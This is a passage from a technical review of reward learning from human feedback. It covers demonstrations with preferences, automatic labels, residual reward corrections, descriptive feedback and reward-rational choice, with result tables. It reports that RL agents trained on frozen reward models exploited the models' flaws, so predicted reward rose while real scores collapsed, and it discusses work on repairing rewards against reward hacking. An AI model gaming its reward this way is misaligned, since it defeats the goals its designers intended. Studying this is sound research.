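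Demonstrations have limits as the only source of a reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, that an agent struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often don't act as they would want a machine to act. Ibarz and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations with preferences:

1. An expert plays between three and nine games.
2. The agent learns to imitate the expert. Its network estimates a value for each action, and training pushes the value of the expert's action at least 1 above all others. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.5, the loss is 0.5.
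3. The imitating agent plays, and a label source judges 500 pairs of its clips.
4. In some experiments, the algorithm also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip of the expert and labels the expert's as better. This yields 1,000 automatic labels without any human time.
5. The reward model trains on all the labels, and the agent trains on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards.
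6. The usual loop of practice and new labels begins. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory, and the imitation loss continues to apply to them.

Automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, three games where an agent rarely scores by chance. In Private Eye, adding preferences without automatic labels gave worse results than imitation alone. A likely reason is that most pairs of early clips tie because neither clip scores, while automatically labeled pairs always have a winner.

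The next table compares the expert with two agents. One learned from demonstrations, 6,800 oracle labels and the automatic labels, and the other from demonstrations and the true reward.

| Game | Expert's average | Agent with preferences | Agent with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
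| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |

Automatic labels did harm in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. These labels rank the expert's clip higher even when the agent's is better, so they can teach the reward model to undervalue good play. Imitation caused a similar problem in Enduro, where the expert averaged 641. Agents reached about 1,600 with preferences alone but 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Gradually removing the imitation loss helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

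Demonstrations took little human time where they mattered most. At 15 steps a second, the demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score. But they require someone who plays well, and they can be fragile. In the games that relied on demonstrations, scores fell to zero when the researchers blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own games.

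Demonstrations do not remove the need for fresh labels either. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models without further labelling, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye learned to exploit flaws in the models. Their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed.

#### Automatic labels for bad behaviour

Examples of bad behaviour are easier to obtain than examples of expert behaviour. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) let a robot act at random for 50,000 steps and give every step the lowest possible reward. They first train the reward model on these values with a squared-error loss. The agent then trains briefly, so that people aren't first asked to judge more random movement.

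With a scripted teacher, this significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of method and task and never significantly hurt it. It also helped in a study where 16 people gave 40 or 48 labels per run on two simple balancing tasks, though 12 of them had a background in AI or machine learning. The method assumes that random behaviour is close to worthless. If a task sometimes requires the agent to do very little, some of the automatic labels will be badly wrong.

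### A rough reward plus preferences

Designers often have a reward function that is partly right. Cao and colleagues keep such a function and use preferences to learn a correction, in what they call a residual reward model:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

Here $r^0$ is the rough reward, or prior, and $r'$ is a neural network. Their sum goes into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, but training changes only $r'$. Suppose the prior gives two ten-step segments totals of 4 and 2, and a person prefers the second. If $r'$ adds −0.2 per step to the first segment and +0.2 per step to the second, the totals become 2 and 4, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the second rises from 12% to 88%.

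The correction always lies between −1 and 1, and the algorithm rescales the prior to a standard deviation of 1. Preferences can therefore reverse the prior's ordering of two steps only if the steps' prior values are less than two standard deviations apart.

Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of prior: a simple handwritten formula, such as the distance from the gripper to the object; a formula GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task; and a reward learned from demonstrations. On two robot-arm tasks, agents trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while adding the correction raised success to 100%. When the researchers instead continued training the demonstration-based reward network itself on preferences, success at pressing a button stalled at 20%, compared with 100% when they kept that network fixed and added the correction.

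The prior also limits the damage from wrong labels, because it doesn't depend on them. The table gives final success rates on the button task when a scripted teacher reversed some of its answers.

| Wrong labels | No prior | Handwritten prior | GPT-5 prior | Prior from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

Even a prior with its sign reversed led to full success on one task, because the network receives the prior's value as an input and learned that low values were good. This relied on accurate labels from an oracle and may not work with fewer or noisier ones.

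Five volunteers gave 400 answers about clips of the window-opening robot, which was enough for agents with a handwritten prior to learn faster and succeed more often than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see each clip's total reward and were told to avoid ties. When two clips looked equally good, the volunteers could easily choose by comparing the totals, so the labels were not independent of the reward. The trial shows that the method can learn from a few hundred human answers, but not how well the correction captures wishes that conflict with the reward, such as a wish for gentler movement.

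For Walker, a natural use of the method would be to rely on the existing reward for forward movement and an upright torso, and on preferences only for the gait. Cao and colleagues' other experiments, including those on a real robot arm, used labels computed from the true task reward, so the correction only had to recover an existing formula.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also adds a learned correction to a handwritten reward. Its loss favours correcting steps that the formula rates too highly, on the grounds that most known examples of reward hacking involve such errors. This suits a formula that gives full reward to one-legged walking. It helps less if the formula gives no reward for something people want, since the correction then has to add reward.

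### Reasons and language

A preference label doesn't show what the judge liked. The three-step segment in the first worked example has predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If it loses to a segment with a total of 0.2, lowering its total to 0.2 by changing each reward equally, as ordinary training does, would give −0.07, 0.23 and 0.03. If the judge marks the second step as the fault, a designer can apply the whole correction to that step, giving 0.2, −0.3 and 0.3. PRIMT does something similar with the steps that a language model has edited.

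Marking a step takes the judge a few more seconds, and a misplaced mark concentrates the error on a single step. For example, people may well mark the moment a robot falls, although the mistake was a bad foothold half a second earlier.

An explanation such as "it kept away from the wall" names a feature and so applies to many segments at once. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, study a numerical version that they call descriptive feedback. A description assigns a value to a kind of situation and action instead of to one segment. Their program produces it in three steps:

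1. It sorts recorded pairs of states and actions into 10,000 clusters of similar pairs.
2. It represents each cluster by its average state and action, and gives it the average environment reward of its members.
3. The reward model learns to predict that value with a squared-error loss. In a second version, the program only reports which of two clusters has the higher value, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies.

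The two versions generally produced the best agents of all the feedback types in the study, and descriptions were also more robust to noise. This is probably because each description covers a single step, while the comparisons covered up to 50 steps, so the reward model had to infer which ones mattered. But training the reward model on 10,000 average rewards is close to giving it the reward function itself. A person can't look at an average of joint positions and torques and assign it a reward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people.

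Ordinary sentences are easier for people to produce, but a program has to translate them. "Keep the gripper higher" doesn't specify how high, at what point in the movement, or whether height matters more than speed. Cao and colleagues cite this translation problem as a reason to prefer comparisons to language instructions. One way around it, which they use for their GPT-5 prior, is to have a language model turn the text into reward code and then use preferences to correct the errors. That prior gave the best results on robot-arm tasks but learned more slowly than the handwritten one on walking, where good movement is harder to describe. GPT-5 wrote five candidates from the task description, and the researchers kept the best one unchanged throughout training, so they did not test corrections that people write as they watch.

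Nayak's group found more direct evidence that stated reasons help. They trained a driving robot's reward model on reasons as well as preferences, and three raters liked the robot's routes far better than when the model had learned from preferences alone.

### Combining several types

Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a common formula for all these kinds of feedback in 2020, called reward-rational choice. It treats whatever a person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, where each option stands for some behaviour:

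$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \bar{R}(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, \bar{R}(c')}}$$

$\bar{R}(c)$ is the average total reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and β is the rationality constant. The types of feedback differ in the options:

| Feedback | Options the person chooses from |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The two segments |
| Demonstration | Every run the person could have produced |
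| Correction | The robot's run and every altered version of it |
| Switching the robot off | Letting it continue, or stopping it |

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model for a comparison and leads to the Plackett-Luce model for a ranking. Because every type of feedback depends on the same reward, an algorithm can add the losses and fit a single reward model. Under the same formula, a demonstration can be much more informative than a comparison, because a choice among 1,000 possible runs can carry about ten bits, while a choice between two carries at most one.

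However, the formula assumes that the person considered all the options. Under it, the Breakout expert's failure to tunnel behind the wall counts as evidence that tunnelling is worth less than what the expert did, even though the expert may never have thought of it or may have lacked the skill. The formula also suits safety limits poorly, because enough reward can always outweigh a violation. PreSA avoids this by giving its safety labels a separate constraint.

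Metz and colleagues trained reward models on six types of feedback, with 10,000 items of each, and used the reward models to train agents on ten tasks.

| Feedback | How the program produced it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Sorted segments into ten bins by return | Squared error |
| Comparison | Compared two returns and dropped close pairs | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | Ran agents trained on the true reward | Bradley-Terry, against random behaviour |
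| Correction | Had such an agent redo the segment and kept the result if it was better | Bradley-Terry, against the original |
| Description | Averaged the reward of a cluster | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | Compared two clusters | Bradley-Terry |

Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons on many tasks, but none was best on every task. Demonstrations did best on Swimmer, for example. On three tasks, some types produced agents as good as those trained on the true reward, but on other tasks, such as Ant, the agents fell far short.

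The correlation between a learned reward and the true one was a poor predictor of the agent's success. On Ant, the correlation was high but the agents did badly, while on Humanoid it was low and the agents came close to expert level. A developer therefore can't choose between feedback types just by checking how well each one's reward model reproduces a known reward.

Metz and colleagues combined the types by averaging the predictions of all six reward models, in one version giving more weight to the more certain models. This matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d it did no better than the average type and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better than all six together. The evidence is stronger for combining demonstrations and preferences in sequence. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for Ibarz and colleagues' agents to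 beat pure imitation in seven of nine games.

### How much of this feedback comes from people

When a program computes ratings, corrections or descriptions from the hidden environment reward, richer types of feedback necessarily reveal more of that reward. If they outperform comparisons in such a test, it is partly because the agent receives more information about the reward. Adding noise to the program's feedback doesn't solve this problem, because people may find some types of feedback much harder to give accurately than others.

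| Work | Richer feedback | Source in the main tests | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResponseRank* | Strength of preference | Annotators for the reward models, return differences for the agents | Reward models only |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Demonstrations and automatic labels | A human expert, with an oracle for most other labels | Human comparisons, but without automatic labels |
| Cao and colleagues | A rough reward | Researchers, GPT-5 or demonstrations, with scripted comparisons | Five volunteers on one task |
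| Muslimani and Taylor | Ratings and automatic low rewards | A scripted teacher | 16 people on two tasks, comparisons only |
| Metz and colleagues | Six types | A program or agents trained on the reward | None |

No agent in these five works learned from preference strengths, ratings or descriptions supplied by people. Among the richer inputs in the table, only demonstrations and handwritten rewards both came from people and were used to train an agent.

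Testing on people is uncommon even for plain comparisons. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their method on anyone other than the authors. Of those that did, only 41% included non-experts, or at most nine of the 45.
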